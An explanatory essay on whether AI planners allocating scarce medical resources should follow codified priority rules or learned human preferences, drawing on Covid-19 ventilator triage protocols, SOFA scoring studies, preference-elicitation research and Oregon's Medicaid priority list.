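# Should AI planners follow official priority rules or learned human preferences?

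## Two ways to decide who comes first

Priority setting means deciding who receives a resource first when there is not enough for everyone. Hospitals do it with intensive-care beds and donated organs, health departments with vaccines, and cities with subsidised housing. The criteria have varied widely. In the 1940s, an expert committee working without public input gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians. It considered how well the drug would work and how soon a soldier could return to duty. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines by weighing patients' social worth and dependants as well as their prognosis. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009), now a standard survey of the subject, opens with both episodes.

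Software now does part of this work. An AI planner is a system that proposes or carries out an order for giving people a scarce resource. It may be a scoring formula, an optimiser that searches for the best overall assignment, or a language model. Its builders must decide where that order comes from. They can use a codified priority rule, which is a written, published ordering or scoring rule that an institution with authority over the resource has adopted. Or they can use learned preferences, which are trade-offs between people or outcomes that a model estimates from human choices, ratings or past decisions.

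A planner could choose different patients depending on which of these sources it follows. Under *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources*, an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics for physicians, allocation policies should ignore whether patients contributed to their own illness. Members of the public often take the opposite view. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares language models with participants in an earlier kidney-transplant study, most of whom gave the kidney to the patient whose behaviour had done less to cause the disease.

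### The forms a codified rule takes

Organ allocation usually has two steps, according to Rahmel's (2014) review of hand and face transplantation in *Vascularized Composite Allografts*. Selection finds the patients for whom an organ is suitable, and ranking puts them in order. Selection can involve hidden value judgments, although it looks technical. Persad and colleagues describe waiting lists that were supposedly first-come, first-served but left out ill or old people, which was a tacit way of rationing by prognosis.

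The simplest way to rank patients is by ordered categories. Urgent patients go ahead of elective ones, local patients go ahead of distant ones within the urgent group, and waiting time breaks any remaining ties. Staff can easily understand and apply such a rule. Its drawback, as Rahmel notes, is that even a huge advantage on a lower criterion can never make up for a small disadvantage on a higher one. Philosophers call this strict hierarchy a lexical ordering. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets organ policy in the United States, had this problem with distance because its categories created hard boundaries. OPTN (2019) gave the example of a line 250 nautical miles from the donor hospital, where patients beyond the line could not rank ahead of patients inside it.

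A point score removes the line between tiers. Each attribute earns points, which are weighted and added into a composite score. OPTN (2021) stresses that under such a score no single attribute decides a match. The order can depend on the weights, as a made-up case shows. One patient scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.1 for waiting time, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. If urgency has a weight of 0.6 and waiting time 0.4, the totals are 0.58 and 0.62, so the patient who has waited longer comes first. Changing only the weights, to 0.7 and 0.3, makes the totals 0.66 and 0.59, so the more urgent patient comes first. Many real systems combine the two designs, with a few broad tiers and a score inside each tier.

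Queues and lotteries need much less information. Most institutions fall back on a queue when they have no policy. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes first-come, first-served as the default under scarcity, practical because it needs little infrastructure or oversight, but weak on accountability. The article reports on a large US health system that instead held a lottery, with better odds for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. As intended, the weighting raised the share of the drug allocated to Black patients compared with an unweighted lottery. But among the people who won an allocation, Black patients were less likely to receive the drug.

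Lotteries also serve as tiebreakers. *Lottery or Triage?* cites influential advice from early in the Covid-19 pandemic to choose at random among patients with similar prognoses. *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* defines a tiebreaker as a factor that decides only when no other relevant difference remains. It cites a survey of 26 US state guidelines, about half of which included one. Similarly, under the AMA opinion, when patients differ very substantially, those whom treatment would save from premature death or extremely poor outcomes come first, followed by those who would gain the most in quality of life. When patients do not differ substantially, physicians should use an "objective, flexible, transparent mechanism", which the opinion leaves for others to choose. The AMA also asks that someone explain the policy to the patients who lose out.

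### The principles behind the rules

Persad and colleagues argue that allocating on medical need alone still requires ethical judgment. A biomedical fact can establish a patient's chance of surviving a transplant, but somebody has to judge how much that chance should count. Emanuel and Persad (2023), in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources*, add that need cannot determine who comes first, since all the candidates have it.

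The 2009 article sorts the available principles into four families and gives a verdict on each principle.

| Core value | Principle | Who comes first | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Lottery | Whoever the draw picks | Include |
| Equal treatment | First-come, first-served | Whoever arrived earliest | Exclude |
| Priority to the worst off | Sickest first | Whoever will fare worst without treatment | Exclude |
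| Priority to the worst off | Youngest first | Whoever has had the least life | Include |
| Greatest total benefit | Most lives saved | The group in which most people survive | Include |
| Greatest total benefit | Prognosis | Whoever gains the most years | Include |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value | People who can help save others | Only in some public health emergencies |
| Social usefulness | Reciprocity | People who made past sacrifices | Only for irreplaceable people with serious losses |

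The verdicts depend on whether a principle is insufficient or flawed. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters, so it needs to be combined with others. A lottery, for instance, gives the same chance to a person who would gain 40 years and a person who would gain four months. A flawed principle allows something irrelevant to affect who is chosen, and combining it with other principles can't fix that. First-come, first-served favours people with wealth and connections, because well-off people hear sooner, travel faster and can sign up on several transplant lists. Sickest-first is flawed for a less obvious reason. Suppose one liver goes to an acutely ill patient today, while a healthier patient has a disease that will destroy her liver next year. If livers will still be scarce then, the rule has favoured the first patient for falling ill earlier, and the second may end up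 worse off.

*How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute these verdicts in many ways, and public opinion can directly contradict them. *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey of 754 physicians, students, religion scholars and lay people in Jordan, asked respondents to name the most important principle in allocating organs. Of those surveyed, 48.5% chose sickest-first, 2.4% youngest-first and 1.3% random choice. A planner trained on those answers would rely heavily on sickest-first, which Persad and colleagues think no acceptable system can include.

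Persad and colleagues propose the complete lives system, which combines youngest-first (adjusted so that adolescents and young adults come before infants), prognosis, lives saved, lottery and, in emergencies, instrumental value. It gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance. Some critics want a lexical ordering of the principles, but Persad and colleagues prefer to balance them and say explicitly that the result is a framework, not an algorithm. Emanuel and Persad take a similar position after the pandemic. They find wide agreement on five values (benefit, mitigating disadvantage, equal moral concern, reciprocity and instrumental value) and hold that the relative weight of each varies with context. A human committee can perhaps work without fixed weights, but software that has to rank two patients needs them, and the ethical literature mostly doesn't provide them. An institution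 can write the weights down, or somebody can try to measure them.

### How a model learns preferences

Measuring preferences usually starts with elicitation, which means asking people structured questions about who should come first. Ranking thirty patients is hard and people make mistakes, but choosing between two is manageable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give this as the reason for pairwise comparison, in which each question asks which of two cases should have priority. Comparing every pair among n cases takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, so thirty cases need 435.

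The Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a ranking. It gives each case a positive score, and the chance that a respondent puts case i before case j is

P(i before j) = score of i / (score of i + score of j)

Suppose patients A and B need the same donated kidney, and B drank heavily for years before falling ill but A did not. If 75 of 100 respondents put A before B, then A's score divided by the sum of both scores must equal 0.75, so A's score is three times B's. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as 300 and 100.

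The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents put B before a third patient, C. B's score is then 1.5 times C's and A's is 4.5 times C's, so the model predicts that 4.5/5.5 of respondents, or about 82%, would put A before C. Sorting the patients by score then gives the ranking.

When researchers do ask about every pair, the scores rarely fit the answers exactly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three imaginary patients. The first beats the second in 63 of 100 choices and the third in 72, and the second beats the third in 58. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64, 71 and 59. Three scores have only two independent ratios, so they usually can't match all three observed percentages.

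Sometimes no ranking fits the answers. Respondents may put A before B, B before C and C before A, a pattern that Pokharel and colleagues call a circular triad. If 60% of respondents make each of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three patients the same score and wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. The coefficient of consistency, a check from the early study of paired comparisons, compares the number of circular triads with the largest possible number. It equals 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible. Anyone can compute it from the answers alone, before trusting the ranking. It does not detect a perfectly consistent prejudice in a respondent or a language model.

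A score ratio of three also does not show whether 100 people each lean somewhat towards A, or 75 people always choose A and 25 never would. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises pooled scores because a single set assumes that people broadly agree, whereas the survey answers behind the kidney scores varied greatly. The ratio does not mean that treating A is three times as important as treating B, either. Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores record how often respondents prefer one patient, and even a near-unanimous preference can be mild. This matters little for sorting patients but a great deal if the planner adds up scores to weigh one A against two Bs.

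Revealed preference analysis infers weights from past decisions or existing rules instead of surveys. It avoids the artificiality of a questionnaire, but it reproduces any flaws in those decisions.

### Four degrees of deference

Suppose the institution that controls the kidney has a codified rule similar to the AMA opinion. The rule ignores patients' contribution to their illness and ranks them by urgency and expected benefit, which puts B first. Survey respondents still put A first by three to one. Who gets the kidney depends on the planner's deference, meaning how much weight it gives the codified rule.

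| Degree of deference | How the planner treats the rule | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Binding constraint | It never departs from the rule | B |
| Default with recorded exceptions | It follows the rule unless a specific ground for departure applies, and logs the ground | B, unless an exception applies |
| One input among several | It combines the rule with the learned scores | Depends on the weight of the rule |
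| No weight | It ranks by the learned scores alone | A |

Under a default with recorded exceptions, the survey result alone cannot justify an exception, because the default would then be meaningless. But if B develops an infection on the day of surgery and cannot have the operation, the kidney goes to A and the reason is recorded in the log.

Treating the rule as one input may be the hardest arrangement to inspect, even though it sounds moderate. Suppose the planner gives the rule a weight w and the survey the remaining 1 − w. The rule contributes 1 for B and 0 for A; the survey contributes 0.25 for B and 0.75 for A. B's total is w + 0.25(1 − w) and A's is 0.75(1 − w), so B comes first whenever w exceeds one third. The planner's choice matches the official rule at a weight of 0.4 and overrides it at 0.3, but a patient who sees only the outcome cannot tell which weight was used. Choosing w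 is therefore itself a priority decision, and a developer may well be the one who makes it.

A planner can follow a binding constraint and still use learned preferences. In the design that Freedman and colleagues tested in simulation, the algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants that the pool of patients and donors allows. It then uses the survey scores only to break ties among solutions of that size, so favoring a patient with a high score never reduces the total number of transplants.

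### Prediction, valuation and authority

Arguments about AI planners often fail to separate prediction, valuation, and authority. Prediction estimates what will happen, such as how likely a patient is to survive. Valuation settles how much each outcome matters. Authority is the right to decide for other people. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a prediction affects no one until a decision rule specifies how to use it, so fairness is a property of the decision and cannot be judged from the prediction alone.

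In emergency referral, the same forecast can lead to different decisions depending on how harmful each kind of error is judged to be. Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency. Sending the patient to hospital is worthwhile when p times the harm of a missed emergency exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of an unnecessary visit. If a missed emergency is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If an unnecessary visit is ten times as harmful, perhaps because the department is overwhelmed, the threshold is 10 in 11, or about 91%. A patient with a 30% chance of an emergency would go to hospital under the first valuation and stay at home under the second.

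In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this relationship to infer language models' priorities from their recommendations. They gave the models 1,248 variants of medical cases, asked for the probability of an emergency in one query and a recommendation in another, and calculated the cost ratio that best explained each model's choices. When the prompt stated no priorities, the implied ratio varied considerably between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. Knowledge was not the main difference, since on the clearest cases the models' probabilities ranked a true emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Yet when earlier researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on those cases, it caught only 48% of emergencies. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product,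 to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, with no increase in needless referrals.

Valuation does not explain everything in that study. ChatGPT Health missed more emergencies than a change of threshold would account for, and nobody outside the company could reproduce its exact configuration. Some small models hardly adjusted when the prompt stated a new ratio, and Anthropic's Claude models adjusted less than that ratio required. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to hand triage to a language model without further instruction, because the model would follow a priority rule that nobody has written down or adopted.

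Language models' unstated priorities also differ from the public's. Hosseini and colleagues gave 12 language models, in 19 configurations, kidney cases much like that of A and B. The models judged patients' responsibility for their own harmful behaviour almost exactly as the human participants did, averaging 4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale. But they mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random, and extended reasoning either made no difference or made them more likely to do so. The codified rule favours B and the survey favours A, but a language model given neither may well propose drawing lots. On whether blame should affect allocation, the models are closer to the AMA than to the public. That may be to their credit, but it makes them poor substitutes for a survey.

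Better forecasts and better surveys do not give anyone the authority to decide who comes first. Freedman and colleagues recruited their respondents through an online job marketplace, and they do not recommend using their weights in practice. They say experts would first have to help choose the attributes, and policymakers, doctors and patients would need a part in setting the weights. Authority can also be missing where people agree on values. Emanuel and Persad observe that national governments can specify and enforce an allocation at home, but no body can enforce one among countries, even though they think the same values apply in both settings.

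The same confusion appears more generally in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers switch between human values, user preferences and stakeholder requirements as the target of alignment, often without giving reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should be aligned with standards that suit their role, and that preferences are data from which a machine can learn those standards. On that view, a survey that favours A is evidence about what a good allocator should do. The planner does not have to follow it, and an institution might examine it and reasonably decline to act on it.

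Official rules and learned preferences also overlap, because a codified rule can contain learned parts. A rule of "most urgent first" needs some way to establish urgency. Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, imagines one patient with a possible stroke, another with a possible brain haemorrhage, and a single CT scanner. Both are urgent, so the rule can't rank them until someone predicts which would lose more by waiting. Segal would give this task to algorithms, which could apply the chosen principle in the same way whichever doctor was on duty. The UK's liver rule includes a statistical prediction of this kind, and the US organ system has used surveys to set weights in an official score. Learned preferences can likewise become a codified rule. If the kidney authority formally adopted the survey scores, the rule and the preferences would be the same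 numbers, so A would come first under all four degrees of deference, barring an exception.

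## Ventilator triage protocols in the Covid-19 pandemic

In early 2020, hospitals around the world feared they would run out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. US states and hospital systems hurried to write or revise their crisis standards of care, the official guidance on treating and ranking patients when demand exceeds capacity. In *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care*, the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group (2020) described the move to crisis standards as a shift of focus from individual patients to the population. Under these standards, a hospital may refuse a ventilator to a patient who would normally get one, or take one away from a patient already using it.

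### The Pittsburgh framework

Many institutions imitated a Pittsburgh protocol published in a leading medical journal in March 2020. A later version, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), takes effect only when critical care is full or nearly full and attempts to transfer patients within the region have failed. A triage officer, usually a critical care or emergency physician, then decides who gets a ventilator in place of the treating doctors, working with a nurse and an administrator if staffing allows. This should make decisions more objective and spare doctors from ruling against their own patients. The officer may not use any principle that is missing from the document.

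Everyone who would qualify for intensive care in normal times remains eligible, including people whose illness is unrelated to the pandemic. The team gives each patient a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with lower scores come first. The risk of dying in hospital adds 1 point if it is below 25%, 2 points up to 49%, 3 up to 75% and 4 above that. Patients whom clinicians expect to die of an end-stage condition within a year, even if they survive the acute illness, get 4 more points. The team subtracts a point for frontline essential workers, a broad group including bus drivers and grocery clerks. It subtracts another for people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which it identifies with a published index of poverty, education, housing and similar measures.

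Two invented patients show how the points add up.

| Item | Accountant, aged 45 | Grocery clerk, aged 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital | 20%: 1 point | 40%: 2 points |
| Death expected within a year | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Frontline essential worker | No: 0 | Yes: −1 |
| Highly disadvantaged neighbourhood | No: 0 | Yes: −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The clerk comes first, despite having twice the accountant's risk of death. But the clerk's total of 0 is not on the 1-to-8 scale, and the framework has no instruction for it. If the team raises the total to 1, the patients tie. The first tiebreaker favours the younger patient when the age difference is significant (otherwise the team draws lots), so the accountant gets the ventilator. A programmer who turned this table into software would have to choose between the two readings, and might not notice that the choice decides who gets the ventilator.

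The framework does not count life expectancy beyond one year, to avoid penalising people with life-shortening disabilities. A patient likely to live 3 more years therefore ranks equally with one likely to live 30. The complete lives system of Persad and colleagues would rank them differently, because it gives weight to the years a patient stands to gain.

At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers compare supply with expected arrivals and decide which scores qualify a patient for care. In a severe shortage, only patients with scores of 1 to 3 might qualify. The team also reassesses patients on ventilators after a trial period whose length depends on the disease. Patients who are improving stay on the ventilator. If others are waiting, patients who have clearly deteriorated are taken off it and receive palliative care.

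Families can appeal a first decision only by claiming that the team miscalculated the score or misused a tiebreaker. Withdrawing a ventilator takes more clinical judgment, so those appeals go to a separate committee of at least three people, whose majority decision is final. Nobody can win an appeal by arguing that the framework itself is wrong. The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's protocol adds a protection by having a committee automatically review every proposed reallocation.

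People can reach different answers even when they apply the same binding rule. Emeruwa (2023), in *Critical Care in a Healthcare Crisis*, compared how raters applied the University of California protocol to consecutive intensive-care patients in Los Angeles, and found relatively poor agreement on the patients' priority. Software would add the points the same way every time, but it would still depend on someone's judgment of, for example, whether a patient is likely to die within a year.

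### Civil-rights complaints and the criteria that went

Disability-rights complaints soon reached the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces anti-discrimination law for the US health department. OCR closed complaints against Pennsylvania in April 2020 and Tennessee that June, after each state revised its triage plan to protect against disability discrimination. In 2021 it gave Arizona technical assistance on both age and disability. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes to 2020 OCR guidance, which stated that hospitals should not deny care on the basis of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgments of a person's worth based on disability or age. Many states responded by playing down age or removing it from their triage plans.

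The 2021 Pittsburgh framework reflects the same concerns. It has no categorical exclusions and does not score quality of life. It also omits any list of conditions that count as fatal within a year, following consultation with disability-rights experts who were concerned that staff would apply such a list as a blanket judgment instead of assessing each patient.

Hermsen and colleagues think the states went too far in limiting the use of age. OCR's guidance was not binding, and no court ever tested it. Federal law also restricts the use of age less than the use of race, sex or disability. It allows a programme to use age as a stand-in for a characteristic that it needs to know and cannot practically measure, and the chance of surviving intensive care seems to be one.

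Much of this dispute concerns two different uses of age. Age can help predict who will survive, which is how Hermsen and colleagues want to use it. It can also be used to give younger people priority on the view that they have a stronger claim because they have had less of life, which is why Pittsburgh kept it as a tiebreaker. A state that removes age from its formula loses both uses, although the objection that older people's lives are not worth less applies mainly to the second.

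### How well SOFA predicted death

Most protocols estimated survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings, for a worst score of 24. A European working group created it in 1994 to describe organ failure in patients with sepsis, not to ration care. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 Covid-19 ventilator policies used SOFA.

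The SOFA score performed badly on Covid-19 patients. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* reports on a study of 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia, about 60% of whom died or went to a hospice. SOFA scores from before they went on a ventilator predicted death significantly worse than age alone. The individual organ scores showed that most patients had severe lung failure and little wrong elsewhere, which may explain why their total scores hardly distinguished one patient from another.

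Hermsen and colleagues ran a larger test on 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest, about 90% of them with Covid-19. They measured how often a score ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived. Random guessing would get 0.5 and perfect ranking would get 1. In the ten hospitals they held back for testing, SOFA alone reached 0.54, and the three broad SOFA categories in New York's guidelines reached 0.51. Adding age raised the result to 0.62 (0.66 in the abstract), which is still a weak basis for deciding who gets a ventilator.

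SOFA's errors also varied with age. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. Among patients over 80, it predicted that 14% would die, but 31% did. A protocol meant to save the most lives by ranking patients on SOFA alone would therefore have turned away some young people in favour of older people who were less likely to survive.

SOFA is also poorly calibrated by race, meaning that the gap between predicted and actual death rates differs between racial groups. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 95,549 Black and White intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015. In the top-priority tier of the original Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients, so Black patients were less likely to die than their scores implied. Death rates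 matched when the researchers relaxed the SOFA cut-offs for Black patients by two points. By that standard, in a severe shortage the system would have wrongly denied top priority in 2,601 of 16,688 Black patients' stays, or 15.6%.

One likely cause is that SOFA measures kidney function by blood creatinine, which tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with equally healthy kidneys. Those patients predate Covid-19, but Hermsen and colleagues found an error in the same direction during the pandemic. SOFA predicted 13.6% mortality for Black patients in their test hospitals, and 12.0% died. Adding age lowered the prediction only to 13.4%. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two rival scores all overpredicted death, especially for Black and Hispanic patients. However, in Emeruwa's simulation of the University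 of California protocol, SOFA scores did not appear to explain racial differences in the risk of death.

The Pittsburgh drafters cited both faults when they replaced SOFA as their suggested predictor with LAPS2, which appeared more accurate and better calibrated by race. They saw major legal and political barriers to using a patient's race directly, so their one-point adjustment for disadvantaged neighbourhoods is partly meant to correct the same bias. SOFA has since been updated. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that the new version was similarly calibrated across recorded racial groups but underestimated deaths among the 14.3% of patients whose race was unknown, who died at nearly twice the overall rate.

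### How often hospitals used the protocols

Hospitals hardly ever ranked patients for ventilators by these rules. In *Can Bioethics Guide Governance in Public Health Emergencies?*, Conley and Davis (2022) conclude that US hospitals "rarely—if ever" used the rationing strategies, and cite news reports that no American who needed a ventilator in the first surge went without one. Arizona activated crisis standards in June 2020 and Idaho did so statewide in September 2021, but this does not show that any triage team scored anyone for a ventilator. None of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied activated its protocol.

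Patients did miss out on care, but through decisions made without a triage team scoring them. Conley and Davis cite a report of a Covid-19 patient for whom 17 hospitals had no room, and who later died waiting for dialysis. They also cite allegations that disabled people in Oregon were denied care when hospitals had no shortage. A hospital can't use its protocol to rank patients it never takes in, and a protocol that applies only during a declared shortage leaves earlier decisions to bedside staff.

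Conley and Davis do not regret that the protocols went unused. They find it horrifying to score lives at all, and would leave such choices to elected officials who consult experts only on basic medical facts. Because the protocols went unused, almost all the evidence about how many lives a triage protocol would save comes from simulations, which is a problem for anyone comparing rules.

### Triage rules computed from patient records

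In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) used such a simulation to design a new rule. They built a Markov decision process from the records of 807 Covid-19 patients who went on ventilators at a Bronx hospital system between March and May 2020. In this kind of model, patients move between states of health with estimated probabilities, and each decision changes those probabilities. Decisions come when a patient first needs a ventilator and after 48 and 120 hours on one, as in New York State's official 2015 guidelines.

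An unconstrained optimiser could produce a rule that nobody understands. The researchers therefore limited their algorithm to small decision trees, which staff can follow under stress and the public can debate. The resulting tree based on SOFA alone excludes patients who score 11 or more at the start, or 10 or more at a reassessment. The New York guidelines are stricter later on, since they may exclude patients who score above 7 and are not improving.

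They then replayed the surge with fewer ventilators than the 253 that the hospitals used at the peak. The results below are for 180 ventilators, on the pessimistic assumption that 99% of patients denied a ventilator would die.

| Rule | Average deaths |
|---|---|
| First-come, first-served | 585.3 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 |
| Decision tree using SOFA | 574.1 |
| Best rule without the tree restriction | 568.5 |

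In reality, with enough ventilators for everyone, 543 of the patients died. The shortage therefore adds about 40 deaths under the New York guidelines and 31 under the tree, roughly a fifth fewer. Requiring a readable rule results in between five and six more deaths than using the unrestricted one.

The result for New York is probably more important than the result for the tree. The official guidelines saved only two or three more people than a plain queue. Over 40% of the patients excluded at the start under the guidelines would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients, so excluding people at random would have done less harm at that stage. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that a rule with so little benefit may not justify taking anyone off a ventilator. Decisions under all the rules were better after 48 hours, which supports giving patients a trial period, as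 Pittsburgh does.

There are reasons to doubt the tree's advantage. The researchers built and tested it on the same 807 patients, so it would probably do less well elsewhere, and they say a new disease would require retraining. Adding age to the tree made it worse, apparently contradicting Hermsen and colleagues. The researchers' explanation is that splitting a small group of patients into more categories makes each estimate less reliable. The Hermsen study deserves more weight on whether age predicts survival, because it had nearly ten times as many patients.

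This method learns predictions rather than human preferences. The researchers chose its values, setting the penalty for a death at 100 and for a survival at 1, and raising penalties by 10% for each further period on a ventilator. The results were stable when they varied these numbers, but no setting gave weight to equal access or to a patient's age as a matter of fairness.

### Preferences elicited for a triage committee

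In *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos (2020) aimed to learn the values themselves. They designed a system for the committees that write triage policies, whose members often disagree. Members would compare whole policies by their results, rather than choose who should get the last bed. The researchers randomly generated 25 policies that rank patients by age and waiting time, and simulated each on UK data from April to July 2020. Members would see how many life-years each policy saved, and the chances of getting a bed and of surviving in each age group.

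The system assumes that each member gives every result a fixed weight and prefers the policy with the higher weighted total. Each answer then rules out some weights. Suppose policy P scores 0.9 for life-years and 0.3 for equal access, while Q scores 0.6 and 0.8. If a member's weight on life-years is w and the rest goes to equal access, preferring Q means that

0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) ≥ 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w)

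which holds only if w is at most 0.625. The system picks its next question to narrow the remaining possibilities usefully. Finally it adds up the members' totals and recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most the group could lose by not choosing its true favourite.

In tests with up to ten questions, well-chosen questions left much less regret than random ones, but the committee had only two members, both simulated. Adding up the members' totals also assumes that their strengths of feeling are comparable, and Johnston and colleagues had not yet studied whether members could gain by answering dishonestly.

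Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) later tested a related method on individual people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They analysed answers from 193 online workers, each of whom answered ten questions chosen by the algorithm and ten chosen at random. The workers then compared the policies that the two sets of answers produced. Of the 155 with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. Opinions varied widely, and 128 of the 193 workers answered the algorithm's questions with a sequence of answers that nobody else gave.

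The 2020 paper suggests that a committee could adopt the recommended policy directly or, more realistically, use it as a starting point for deliberation. Either way, learned preferences would help the committee choose a codified rule for doctors to follow. This seems a better use of learned preferences than ranking patients at the bedside, because the committee can see what a policy does before anyone's life depends on it. It still matters whose preferences the system learns. In the online study, 78% of participants were under 40 and none were 70 or older, although every policy they compared ranked patients by age and waiting time.

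## Public health priority lists: Oregon Medicaid and Covid-19 vaccines

Thirty years before Johnston and colleagues proposed learning a triage committee's values, Oregon surveyed its residents and used their answers in a formula to rank medical treatments. The ranking was for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which US states run with federal money. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants. Medicaid then refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. Baker (1999) recounts in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* that the public outcry left legislators looking for a defensible way to decide what to cover.

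Oregon legislators decided to insure everyone below the poverty line, raising the number of people eligible from about 130,000 to 210,000, and to pay for it by covering fewer treatments. In 1989 they created the Health Services Commission, whose 11 members included five doctors, to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would fund treatments from the top of the list until the money ran out. It could not change the order, according to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan.

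### The 1990 formula

The commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, such as appendicitis and appendectomy. For each pair it calculated

cost ÷ (net benefit × duration of benefit in years)

Net benefit is the improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. The result is the cost of one quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year in perfect health or its equivalent, and treatments with the lowest cost per year ranked first.

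Clinicians estimated patients' chances of being dead, in perfect health or in various states of ill health after five years, with and without treatment. The value of each state came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who rated 23 symptoms and six limitations on daily life from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) explains how the commission turned these ratings into weights. If a respondent gave 90 to the best possible health and 72 to having trouble talking, the 18-point difference meant that trouble talking lowered the value of perfect health by 0.18. The commission used the average weight across respondents.

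The office, which advised Congress, also published a full evaluation of the plan. Terdal (2024) reproduces it in his testimony to Oregon legislators, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The evaluation gives these figures for surgery on chronic ear infections.

| Outcome after five years | Value | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
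| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Limited recreation and trouble thinking clearly | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |

Multiplying each chance by its value and adding the results gives 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, so the net benefit is 0.241. The operation cost $1,500 and its benefit would last 69 years:

1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69) = about $90 per quality-adjusted life year

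Baker puts the figure for an appendectomy at $122. On these numbers, the ear operation ranks above the appendectomy, although untreated appendicitis is far more likely to kill.

The ear result depends heavily on the clinicians' estimate that 15% of untreated patients would die within five years, which looks much too high. If instead 1% would die with or without treatment and the other 14% would be in perfect health, the net benefit falls to 0.101, the price rises to about $215, and the appendectomy ranks above the ear treatment. One doubtful estimate can reverse the order of two treatments, even if the survey measured people's values perfectly.

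### Rankings that people rejected

The commission released its first list in May 1990. Its chair called the list "disastrous", and diaper rash came out as a top concern, according to CancerNetwork's *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List Medical Services*. DiPrete and Coffman note that crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above very serious conditions whose treatments were moderately expensive and moderately effective. Dental caps ranked nearly as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can cause fatal bleeding.

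The physician David Eddy defended the method in 1991. By Baker's summary, Eddy replied that critics of the dental example had forgotten about cost, because the same money would pay for either one ectopic pregnancy operation or capping 105 teeth. The formula gives these two options about the same total benefit. Anyone who still prefers the operation must think that small benefits to many people do not simply add up to the value of saving a life.

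David Hadorn, also writing in 1991, argued that the public reacted as it did because Oregon's list let cheap, minor treatments compete with life-saving ones, which clashed with the "rule of rescue". The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined this term in 1986 for the felt duty to save people who face imminent death. He thought the duty had great moral significance but could become a compulsion "more instinctive than rational" (quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*). According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, Jonsen observed that decision-makers accept efficiency as a reason to refuse treatments that improve life, but not treatments that save it.

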